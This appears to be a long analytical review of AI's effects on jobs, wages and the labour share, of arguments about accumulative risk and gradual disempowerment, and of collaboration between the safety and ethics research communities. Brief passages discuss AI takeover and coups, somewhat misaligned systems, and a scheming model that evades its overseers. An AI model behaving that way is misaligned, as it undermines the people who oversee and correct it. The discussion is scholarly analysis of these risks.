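Researchers at AI companies have supplied much of the information for this debate. The exposure ratings in the payroll study come from Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 per cent could have at least half affected. The ratings estimate what models could do, but employers may never use models for those tasks.

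Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to job tasks and labels each use "automative" if the model does the work for the person, or "augmentative" if it helps the person do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these labels with payroll data and found that young people's employment had fallen most in occupations with a high share of automative use. In an analysis that included both kinds of use and overall usage, one standard deviation more automative use was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the association weakened with age. Augmentative use was associated with slightly more employment for workers over 40. This is the best evidence that the way people use AI matters for employment, and interest rates alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

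The labels have limits because Claude itself assigns them and its users may not be typical of everyone who uses AI. The March 2025 release behind the main results covered only the consumer application, not companies' use of Claude within their own systems. It is also impossible to tell from a conversation whether an employer later cut a job, and a student's request for help with accounts can look much like one from a firm doing without a bookkeeper.

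Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used the same index to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They report that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in heavily exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had adjusted but base pay had not.

Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment company Apollo Global Management, call their estimates causal, which assumes that wages in exposed and unexposed occupations would have moved together without AI. They found the largest effects among service workers and the lowest paid. Low wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown in wage growth could have happened without AI. Until researchers can explain why the two studies disagree, neither gives a reliable estimate of how much AI has cost workers.

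### Productivity and the labour share in late 2026

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020 (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). But quarterly figures are erratic, and the increase over a full year was 2.4 per cent, close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947. Growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.3 per cent a year, up from 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle, but that period began three years before ChatGPT's release. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, 2026).

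The labour share has fallen further than productivity growth alone would suggest. In the third quarter it was 52.7 per cent of non-farm business output, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Hourly pay had risen by only 0.7 per cent after inflation over the previous year. On a broader Commerce Department measure, employees' pay and benefits were on track to fall below half of national income over a full year for the first time since 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

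Most of this decline came before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the business series fell from 66.2 per cent in 1960 to between 54 and 57 per cent for most of the period since 2010. AI could account for at most a small part of the fall since 1960, though possibly more of the latest drop. It could also lower the national labour share without replacing workers, because companies that sell chips and computing power can earn enormous profits with relatively few staff.

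These official figures measure workers' overall share of economic output, but do not separate the effects of AI from those of market power, interest rates or the mix of industries. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said at Yale in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). He still advised the country to prepare for serious short-term disruption, because workers would struggle to adjust if firms adopted AI quickly.

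### The case for making work a safety priority

In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that safety researchers have concentrated on misuse and extinction while neglecting the "systematic disruption of human agency and economic dignity in the workforce". They suggest that this disruption may be the greatest immediate risk from AI.

One of their reasons is speed. They think companies are now moving from assisting workers to replacing them too abruptly for workers to adapt, whereas past automation created new tasks in which people had an advantage. They connect this with how people save. People borrow when young and save in middle age because they expect a fairly predictable career. If AI makes careers unpredictable, people may have to save more against sudden losses, while those with little money cannot protect themselves at all.

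Their other main reason is that the gains may go to a few owners. They compare AI companies to "extractive institutions", economists' term for arrangements that concentrate wealth and power, and accuse them of profiting from writers' and artists' work without paying fairly for it. They also argue that poorer countries will have to buy AI from richer ones, and that students who rely on chatbots will learn less. As evidence of harm to workers, they cite a study that found 21 per cent fewer advertisements for freelance writing and coding work after ChatGPT's release, and 17 per cent fewer for image creation after image generators appeared. Clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, so these figures may be an early warning, but we can't tell from them what will happen to permanent staff.

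Hazra and colleagues want governments to expand unemployment insurance and retraining. They also call for disclosure of training data, royalties for creators, watermarks on AI-made content, better tools for detecting it, and a larger role for workers in making AI policy. They ask AI researchers to make data and models open so that a few giant companies do not control the technology.

They discuss three objections but directly answer only the first, that safety should deal only with catastrophe. They reply that economic damage could itself build up into one. The other two objections are that markets will adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, and that technical methods will work better than labour policy.

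The evidence from 2026 partly supports the objection about markets, since total employment has held up and older workers in exposed jobs have done well. But a recovery that takes decades is little help to a 55-year-old bookkeeper, and a technology that can do many kinds of mental work may not leave people as many new tasks as past automation did. The objection is a better argument against slowing AI down than against helping the people AI leaves worse off.

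Most of the remedies Hazra and colleagues propose do not require alignment research, which is a more awkward problem for their argument. Legislators can extend unemployment insurance without understanding reward models. Royalties would pay an author whose books trained a model, but probably not a bookkeeper who never published anything. Opening up models could even speed the loss of jobs, because every bookkeeping firm could then automate cheaply, though it might also spread the profits more widely. Hazra and colleagues show that lost work deserves attention, and under a broad definition it belongs to AI safety, but they do not show that safety researchers are best placed to deal with it.

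### Building for assistance or for replacement

Developers make some choices that affect jobs. For example, a bookkeeping system can post every entry itself and send the owner finished accounts, or it can prepare entries, mark the doubtful ones and explain them to a bookkeeper, who decides. The payroll evidence on automative and augmentative use gives some reason to expect that the second design would be better for employment, especially if the bookkeeper can use the time saved for work that customers will pay for.

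But a tool that assists a worker can still replace that worker's colleagues. Hazra and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8 per cent faster. If they saved the same share of time on all their work and demand for software did not grow, 44 programmers could do the work of 100. The same happens in the bookkeeping example, where the thousand remaining staff all use AI as an assistant. The employer also decides how to use a general-purpose model, and can remove the bookkeeper's approval step whenever the system seems reliable enough.

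Design probably matters more for training the next generation of experts. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2024), students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they had to work without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. A bookkeeping system could likewise have trainees attempt an entry before it shows its own. This would slow the work, and a firm that expects its trainees to leave may not want to pay for the extra time.

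What developers measure also influences what they build. Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so progress towards that goal is also progress towards replacing workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark that compares models' work with professionals' on economically valuable tasks, where models already matched or beat the professionals nearly half of the time. Testing what professionals achieve with a model's help would give developers a reason to improve the combination, and the results could be very different, as Bean and colleagues found with medical chatbots.

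Tests of job tasks are still useful to people outside the companies. A government or a college can use them to see that models are becoming good at bookkeeping before the effect appears in payrolls, but not to predict how quickly firms will adopt the models or whether demand will grow.

Competition limits what one developer can achieve by refusing to sell AI that replaces workers, because customers who want to cut staff could buy it from a rival. Similarly, Hazra and colleagues write that companies avoid watermarks for fear of losing customers to competitors that do not use them.

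### Who pays for the transition

The design of an AI system doesn't determine who keeps the money it saves. In the second row of the bookkeeping table, the firm's wage bill falls by $60 million a year and its sales rise by $40 million. If the AI system costs $20 million, the firm gains $80 million a year. Suppose the thousand dismissed bookkeepers spend six months without work and then find jobs paying $50,000. Together they lose $35 million in the first year and $10 million in each later year. The firm could compensate them in full and still gain $45 million in the first year.

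A more accurate or more obedient model would not make the firm share its gains with the people it dismissed. A union contract might, and the Writers Guild of America has already bargained over the use of AI in scriptwriting. A law on severance pay could also do it. Barr hopes competition will turn AI into a cheap commodity whose benefits spread widely, but competition also makes it harder to get the firm to share its gains. If rivals drive down the price of bookkeeping, much of the gain goes to thousands of small businesses, and the firm may not have enough left to compensate its former workers. A government would then have to raise the money through general taxation.

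## Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

According to two recent arguments about existential risk, AI could ruin humanity's prospects through harms like propaganda and lost work, even if no machine seizes power. A government will tax people who gain from AI to compensate bookkeepers who lose their jobs only if it has some reason to care about the bookkeepers. The arguments concern what happens if such reasons weaken, along with the trust and spare capacity that help a society through a crisis.

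### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk comes from one abrupt, overwhelming event, typically caused by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal, like Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor.

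An electricity grid shows why a gradual build-up of load can matter more than the failure that triggers a collapse. Suppose ten power lines share a load equally and each can carry 100 units. With a total load of 800, each carries 80. If one line fails, the other nine carry about 89 each and the grid keeps working. But if the load has crept up to 950, each line carries 95, and the same failure leaves the other nine with about 106 each, so the whole grid goes down.

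Kasirzadeh applies this kind of reasoning to economic, political and military systems, which also depend on one another.

| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing limited harm |
| Spread | Rapidly, to every important part of society | Along particular connections, such as from a power cut to a stock market |
| Course | The system gains power faster than anyone can stop it | Repeated damage uses up the capacity to recover |

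### A "perfect storm" in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040. Five kinds of harm have been growing for years, and their initials give the scenario its name, MISTER:

- Manipulation: deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible.
- Insecurity: criminals use hijacked household devices to attack infrastructure, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens.
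- Surveillance and erosion of trust: democracies watch their citizens much as authoritarian states do, and people censor themselves.
- Economic destabilisation: automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes that a basic income would require, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth.
- Rights infringement: AI systems profile people unfairly, often without anyone having to explain or answer for the result.

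The collapse then happens in six steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents.
2. Financial markets, which AI-driven manipulation had already made unstable, crash.
3. Riots break out, and years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions become erratic.
5. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response.
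6. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The scenario shows how several harms could make one another worse, but its trigger, a blackout across three continents, would be a disaster even for a prosperous society whose citizens trusted one another. To learn what the accumulated harms contribute, we would have to compare the scenario with the same attack on a society without them. Distrust would plausibly slow the repairs, but it is much less clear that it would make the damage permanent.

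Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how harm could reach everyone, but not why nobody could recover. Connections also help with recovery, as when countries share vaccines. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, severe disruption does not by itself establish extinction, a permanent loss of civilisation or an irreversible loss of human control. The last step of the scenario therefore needs a separate argument about what would stop survivors from rebuilding.

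### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route to catastrophe that needs no final shock. Their argument has five premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and participation.
2. AI will offer cheaper or better substitutes for people in almost all of these roles.
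3. Competition pushes companies and governments to adopt the substitutes, because those that hold back fall behind.
4. As the dependence on people ends, so does much of the pressure to serve them, and votes, laws and property rights are too weak to replace it.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.

If all five claims are true, humanity could permanently lose control of its civilisation. None of them requires an AI system to disobey its operator or plan a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls such dangers systemic, because they can arise from interactions among systems that all work as designed. For example, automated trading programs respond to one another and can move a market in ways that none of their owners controls.

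Automation could weaken the pressure on a government to heed its workers by making it less dependent on taxing their wages. Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half of the workers went on strike for a year or left the country, it would lose 40 per cent of its revenue. Suppose that after widespread automation it raises $200 billion, but only $10 billion comes from wages. Losing half of the workers would then reduce its revenue by 2.5 per cent. The government could afford to be more generous than before, but it would risk much less revenue by ignoring its workers.

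*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its revenue from oil or other resources rather than from its citizens' work. The paper gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for extensive public services. But both are monarchies whose citizens have little say in who governs them, which shows that people can keep an income while having little power. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. The comparison suggests that a state's independence from its taxpayers is dangerous mainly where institutions are already weak.

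### How losses in one system spread to others

| System | What it has needed from people | How AI could replace them | Effect on the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour and judgment | AI does the work and makes business decisions | People have less money to support parties, unions and newspapers |
| State | Taxes, officials, soldiers and police | Taxes on AI, automated administration and security | Governments have less reason to share out income or tolerate dissent |
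| Culture | Writers, artists, teachers and friends | AI-made content and AI companions | People may come to favour handing more decisions to machines |

The dismissed bookkeepers, for example, can no longer afford their union dues, so companies that sell AI meet less opposition in parliament. The government depends on those companies for revenue and hesitates to raise their taxes, which leaves the bookkeepers even poorer. Meanwhile, AI systems write most of what voters read, and voters come to see human officials as slow and unreliable. A party that promises to automate the civil service wins the next election.

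The cultural part of the argument also draws on history. A movement whose ideas ruined its followers has tended to die out, because nobody was left to grow its food or defend it. If machines do that work, a movement could be disastrous for people and still prosper. Tom Davidson, a critic of the overall argument, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

These connections can also protect people. Well-paid citizens can support a free press, which helps them elect governments that tax AI and share the proceeds. The second premise, that people become less useful to all three systems at about the same time, is meant to explain why the connections would harm people instead.

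### Attempts to make the argument precise

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central loop mathematically, using an AI system that influences a person only through advice. The person's reliance on the system changes over time, so the advice can affect how much influence the system has later. A system with no other powers might therefore still gain control over what someone does. But the model covers only one person, and a society has rival advisers, newspapers and elections that could interrupt the loop.

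*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains how people could keep their votes and formal authority while losing actual power. Institutions would treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it wherever they could. For example, a minister who formally approves 10,000 automated benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each. The minister can legally refuse any of them but has no time to find out which ones to refuse. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper also makes the much stronger claim that it would make the loss of power irreversible.

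*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for smaller losses of control in people's real use of chatbots. One kind occurs when a conversation leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically theirs. Deferring to a chatbot is not in itself a loss of control, any more than following a good doctor's advice is. The study connects such conversations to Kulveit and colleagues' argument through competition. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well, more of the economy and culture will drift away from those values. Evidence about conversations can show a possible starting point for this drift, but whether the drift follows depends on how companies and governments behave.

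### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies that slide towards disaster with little resistance, in scenarios that include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would check it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already tried strikes, hunger strikes and sabotage of training data. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

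Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and social security, China's ruling party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. A loss of human influence in one of these places would not necessarily be global or permanent.

This is a good reason to doubt that any decline would be smooth, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Writers Guild could bargain over AI because studios still needed writers. A strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers, so resistance has the best chance while people still have that leverage.

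Society may well adapt in time, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, before the technology arrives. This could bring laws that protect people's influence, but it could also bring violent conflict between those whose livelihoods depend on AI and those it has shut out, so adaptation might itself be very harmful.

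### Owners, voters and obedient machines

The fourth premise faces a more direct challenge, because people own the AI systems. Davidson points out that if people stop earning wages and AI systems do not earn any, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. Human owners of capital would also dominate demand for culture, even if AI systems produced it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

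On this view, a few people will probably become extremely powerful while most others lose influence. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) supports the economic part of that prediction. Everyone can sell their mental work, but a small minority owns most capital and an even smaller one owns AI services. Without redistribution, a narrow group such as the owners of AI laboratories and data centres would probably take most of the gains.

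Davidson asks how this small group could also lose control. A few dozen people would run the leading companies and governments. If alignment worked, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and they could agree to stop competing before they all lost. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He describes this estimate as rough, made after a couple of days' work.

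Kulveit replied to such objections in the essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). When he says that people may lose economic power, critics answer that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why the state may stop serving people, they say culture and democracy will prevent it, and when he turns to culture, they suggest an economic or political solution. Each answer is reasonable alone, but if these protections all depend on people being useful, they all weaken as people become less useful.

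Kulveit also argues that the most capable AI systems will probably come from a powerful company or government, and that an obedient system will serve that institution rather than an ordinary citizen. The leaders of these institutions may also have less freedom than Davidson assumes, because a chief executive who refuses to automate can be replaced by someone who will.

Pensioners are a useful test of the fourth premise. Most of them no longer work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This shows that people can keep political influence without selling their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and whose taxes the state still needs. Nobody has yet seen whether votes would protect people as well in a country where almost no one worked.

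Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI products for particular markets. Their systems do not seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and whoever uses them gains an advantage. People adopt ideologies that justify what they are doing, and they prefer AI systems that play down the danger. Anyone who holds back controls a shrinking share of resources. He finds this case more convincing than he expected. But it relies on misalignment, and he suspects the systems would not stay somewhat misaligned for long, because they would either help people fix the fault or turn out to be dangerous enough to seize power.

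Davidson has a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but the bookkeepers would have no influence whether machines or a few hundred owners made the decisions. A permanent oligarchy might also count as an existential catastrophe if it drastically and irreversibly reduced what most of humanity could hope for.

### Could any evidence count against these arguments?

Nobody can measure how much strain a society is under and how much it can bear, the way engineers can for a power line, so "accumulation" could become a label for any series of bad events. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also allows for temporary recoveries, so even a decade of improvement would not refute it.

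She answers the related objection, that the process is too complex to predict, by calling this complexity a strength. She argues that it reflects how societies work and gives researchers reason to look for interactions, early warning signs and dangerous thresholds. She proposes computer simulations to develop the idea but does not set the thresholds herself. Her answer outlines further research more than it defends the hypothesis, which will be hard to test until someone names a measurable sign of declining resilience. One candidate is recovery time, since hospitals, markets and local governments should take longer to recover from shocks of the same size if harms from AI are accumulating.

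Kulveit and colleagues' argument is somewhat easier to test because it links how much a state depends on its people to how well it serves them, and both can be measured. Workers' share of American output has fallen since 1960, yet public spending on pensions and health care has grown over the same period. This counts against a simple version of the argument in which every fall in workers' share of income brings worse treatment. It is weak evidence about a state that hardly needs workers, because the United States has never come close to being one. The best evidence might therefore come only after people had lost much of the power to act on it.

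### Slow decline and sudden takeover need different remedies

Kasirzadeh recommends combining different policies for the two kinds of risk. For decisive risk, she wants central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI, strict rules for its development and emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies to monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they track dangers to the whole banking system. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work against a gradual loss of control must happen after development, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

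Gradual disempowerment may also be less urgent than faster dangers. Davidson argues that a takeover or an AI-assisted coup may be too late to stop by the time it is visible, whereas people can study gradual disempowerment as it develops and respond with the help of better AI. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned systems could be good, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. Kulveit accepts that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first, but he thinks it also makes coups more likely.

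Waiting is also risky, because early choices can be hard to reverse. Britain settled its dispute over the width of railway tracks by law in 1846, and later railways had to follow that decision. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* similarly argues that governments should pass a tax on AI while they still need their citizens' support, because they would have less reason to do so afterwards. This argument is persuasive for measures worth having anyway, but weaker for a broad ban on replacing human workers, which would give up large benefits to prevent an uncertain harm.

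### Which present harms would matter

If either argument holds, some work on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk. Examples include keeping hospitals running when their AI systems fail, helping people verify who sent a message, giving citizens a secure income that does not depend on wages, and preserving a real right of appeal against automated decisions. These measures protect either society's ability to recover or people's power to correct what goes wrong. The arguments also make it more important to evaluate how AI affects whole institutions, the level that developers have examined least.

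This doesn't mean that every present harm is a step towards catastrophe. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and for her scenario she chose harms that could affect whole systems. A model that makes more arithmetic mistakes in African American English is unfair to people who use that dialect, but nobody has shown that this makes the collapse of civilisation more likely. Remedying a present harm also doesn't always reduce the larger danger. In Jha and colleagues' example, training a model to make fewer false statements might also help a scheming model evade its overseers.

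Present harms matter even if they never contribute to a catastrophe. A defendant who stays in jail because of a faulty risk score suffers an injustice even if the courts and every other institution remain strong. If researchers cared about such harms only because they might contribute to a collapse, they would have to ignore any harm that did not destabilise society. The people with the least power would suffer most, because a society can usually mistreat them for a long time without endangering itself.

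## What collaboration between disciplines asks for and how much of it happens

Harms from AI pass through hospitals, elections, payrolls and courts, so preventing them takes knowledge that most AI engineers lack. Supporters of the sociotechnical view want specialists in these institutions, and the people who depend on them, to work with alignment researchers. For the hospital chatbot, that could mean:

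| Source of knowledge | What it would supply | Question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental psychology | Tests of human judgment | Do nurses notice a wrong prescription in a well-written draft? |
| Institutional design | Rules for deciding and objecting | Who can switch the service off, and who hears appeals? |
| Economics | Analysis of incentives and side effects | Will managers cut the telephone line once the chatbot is running? |
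| Law | Rules about responsibility and proof | Who compensates a patient whom bad advice has injured? |
| History of technology | Evidence from earlier machines | Did staff lose skills when other equipment took over routine work? |
| Affected groups | First-hand experience | Why do some patients still prefer to telephone? |

Engineers can answer part of each question, for instance by counting how many drafts contain mistakes. Their knowledge is most clearly limited on matters of human judgment, law and patients' experience.

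### Experiments on human judgment

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, made an early case for this kind of help in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that anyone who trains AI on human judgments needs to find out how good those judgments are.

The main example is debate, a proposed training method for questions that people cannot answer reliably without help. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. Suppose one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because each system benefits from pointing out what the other left out.

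Debate works only if honest arguments beat dishonest ones when real people judge them. Irving and Askell expected that debate could help a careful judge reach answers beyond their own knowledge, but that a prejudiced judge would reward whichever system exploited the prejudice.

Using a panel of judges can also amplify their strengths or weaknesses, as Condorcet's jury theorem shows. Suppose the judges make their mistakes independently and the majority decides:

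| Each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

A technical team cannot tell from its algorithm which row describes people judging a particular kind of question. Someone has to test those people and check whether they share a bias, because a large panel is much less useful if everyone makes the same mistake.

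AI systems could not hold such debates in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played every part. They had tried a game in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it to a judge who could not see it. At the end, each debater could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won, but the researchers distrusted this result because a judge could catch a human liar by demanding many details quickly, which might not work on a machine.

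The researchers also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge, who was present throughout, believed the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question that the honest expert never noticed. The next time, the researchers let the judge ask questions. Social scientists who design experiments have long experience with problems like this. When Irving and Askell announced their paper, OpenAI was hiring some full-time.

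Today's models can serve as the debaters, but it is still uncertain how well people can judge the debates. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, people were poor at noticing inaccurate claims, but they had no second debater to point out falsehoods, so the result is weak evidence about whether debate would help them.

Irving and Askell ask for less than their title suggests. They mostly discuss aligning a system with one person, because they think even that is hard. The colleagues they want are people who can run careful experiments, so someone could accept their whole argument and still leave questions of fairness and power to others. But they show that a method intended for very capable systems can depend on social science, and Lazar and Nelson's claim about future dangers depends on this.

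### The research agenda of Curtis and colleagues

In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) call on a much wider range of disciplines. Their agenda came mostly from discussions at a 2023 workshop held by the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, among people who wanted groups that usually work apart to cooperate more. The 14 authors dropped ideas that had little support, that required no new research or that nobody was available to discuss in depth.

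Of the 15 remaining proposals, seven concern AI governance, including support for whistleblowers and experiments on how groups of citizens reach agreement. Five are about understanding AI systems, for example by investigating accidents and testing reward models. The other three deal with AI's effects on society, including polarisation and manipulation.

#### Liability law

One governance proposal is to work out who should be legally responsible when AI causes harm. Curtis and colleagues want researchers to study how existing laws apply, predict how regulators will use them, and develop records, such as audit logs, that help establish what caused an injury. Legislators could also change who has to prove the cause and how strong the proof must be.

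The burden of proof affects how much a company spends on safety. Suppose an extra check on the hospital chatbot would cost its developer $2 million a year and prevent 30 injuries, each costing a patient $100,000. If the developer had to pay for every injury, the check would save it $3 million and be worth buying. But if patients could prove the cause in only half of the cases, the check would save it $1.5 million, and letting the injuries happen would be cheaper. The engineers who design the log cannot decide whether a patient without access to it should lose the case.

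#### Feedback from affected groups

Another proposal would require developers to get feedback from a wide range of groups before deploying a powerful system. Curtis and colleagues argue that people whose lives a technology shapes should have a say in how others use it, and that these people often know more about how it will affect them. They may have experience of similar systems, hear about other people's experiences and have a stronger motive to find out. Some harms also appear in one group before they reach everyone else, so listening to that group can give early warning.

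These reasons can lead to different processes. A developer who wants only information can interview the hospital's callers and then ignore their wishes. The callers' right to a say means little unless their objections can delay or change the product. Curtis and colleagues expect regulators will have to require such feedback, but do not say what a developer must do when a group objects.

Another source of such knowledge is a regular survey by the University of Southern California's Neely Center, which asks a representative sample of Americans about good and bad experiences on social media. The centre surveys users because companies' own figures concentrate on content that breaks their rules, and a post that makes people afraid of a minority can encourage violence without breaking any rule. The centre has extended the survey to chatbots, and few users reported harm in 2023.

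Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that their backgrounds are limited and that future versions would benefit from experts in social justice, legal theory and international governance. Several of their proposals depend on those subjects.

### The disagreements at Stanford

Safety and ethics researchers also met at the Stanford workshop for two days in November 2023. According to Valenzuela and Harding, participants widely agreed that preference training has limits, and many thought it comes too late in a model's development. They found it harder to agree on what should replace or supplement it.

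One dispute was about companies that consult the public. After researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic presented STELA and Collective Constitutional AI, audience members asked whether a consultation run by a leading developer could be legitimate, and whether advocacy groups had to take part. Some worried that requiring broad consensus would favour majority opinions. A developer could instead train several models on different constitutions, but would then have to decide which groups got their own model.

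Participants also disagreed about whose standards a model should follow. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech suggested training models on stories, which show how people in a community expect one another to behave. A model could then adapt to different settings without a fixed list of values. The audience replied that someone would still have to choose whose norms counted within each community, and Riedl accepted that there was no technical solution for including minorities' norms.

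Marie-Therese Png of Oxford argued that consultation had to be global, because AI companies rely on cheap labour in poorer countries whose people have little say in the technology. But it was unclear whom to invite, since consulting only current users would exclude people who do not yet have access to AI. Very long consultations could also delay justice for people AI has already harmed.

Participants also disagreed about how much of social life researchers can put into a formula. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut proposed a score from 0 to 1 for the alignment between any two entities, from large molecules to whole societies. The score is purely descriptive, so it would not show whether alignment was good. Participants saw a use for simulations of social risks, such as one that compared methods of contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic, but warned that researchers sometimes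 formalise a concept before they understand it.

### How often the two camps write together

*Mind the Gap!* measures collaboration by co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or AI ethics. They sorted these using 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They called a paper "pure" if it had terms from only one list and "mixed" if it had terms from both, and they labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together.

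The study's main figure is its homophily: 83.1 per cent of co-authorship links joined people from the same camp. About 47 per cent of links joined two safety researchers, 36 per cent joined two ethics researchers and 17 per cent crossed between the camps. If people had chosen co-authors regardless of camp, roughly half of the links would have crossed.

Part of this difference comes from how the study labels researchers. A safety paper counts towards the safety label for everyone who wrote it, so co-authors tend to share a label even if nobody avoids the other group. One of the study's tests compares the real network with copies in which the labels are shuffled at random. Shuffling removes this automatic similarity, so the comparison makes the real network look more divided than it is.

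Another problem is how the study treats mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of the network. Under its definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together, because the paper would have counted towards both of their labels. Any link between the camps must therefore involve a mixed author, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they assigned mixed authors to a camp.

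The study also traces chains of co-authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. Reachability is the share of author pairs linked within a given number of steps. Bridge concentration is the share of the shortest chains between the camps that pass through a small group of well-connected authors.

| Measure | Real network | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
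| Cross-camp pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest cross-camp chains through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest cross-camp chains through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The result for five steps shows some separation between the camps. Within the safety camp, 23.6 per cent of pairs had a connection that short, but within the ethics camp only 15.0 per cent did, slightly less than the share of cross-camp pairs. At seven steps, the difference between cross-camp pairs and the average for pairs within a camp was not statistically significant.

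The top 5 per cent carried almost as many of the chains with random labels as with the real ones, so a few prolific authors connect this network whatever they study. Roytburg and Miller conclude from the bridge figures that contact between the camps is fragile because it depends on a few people, but this concentration is very weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics.

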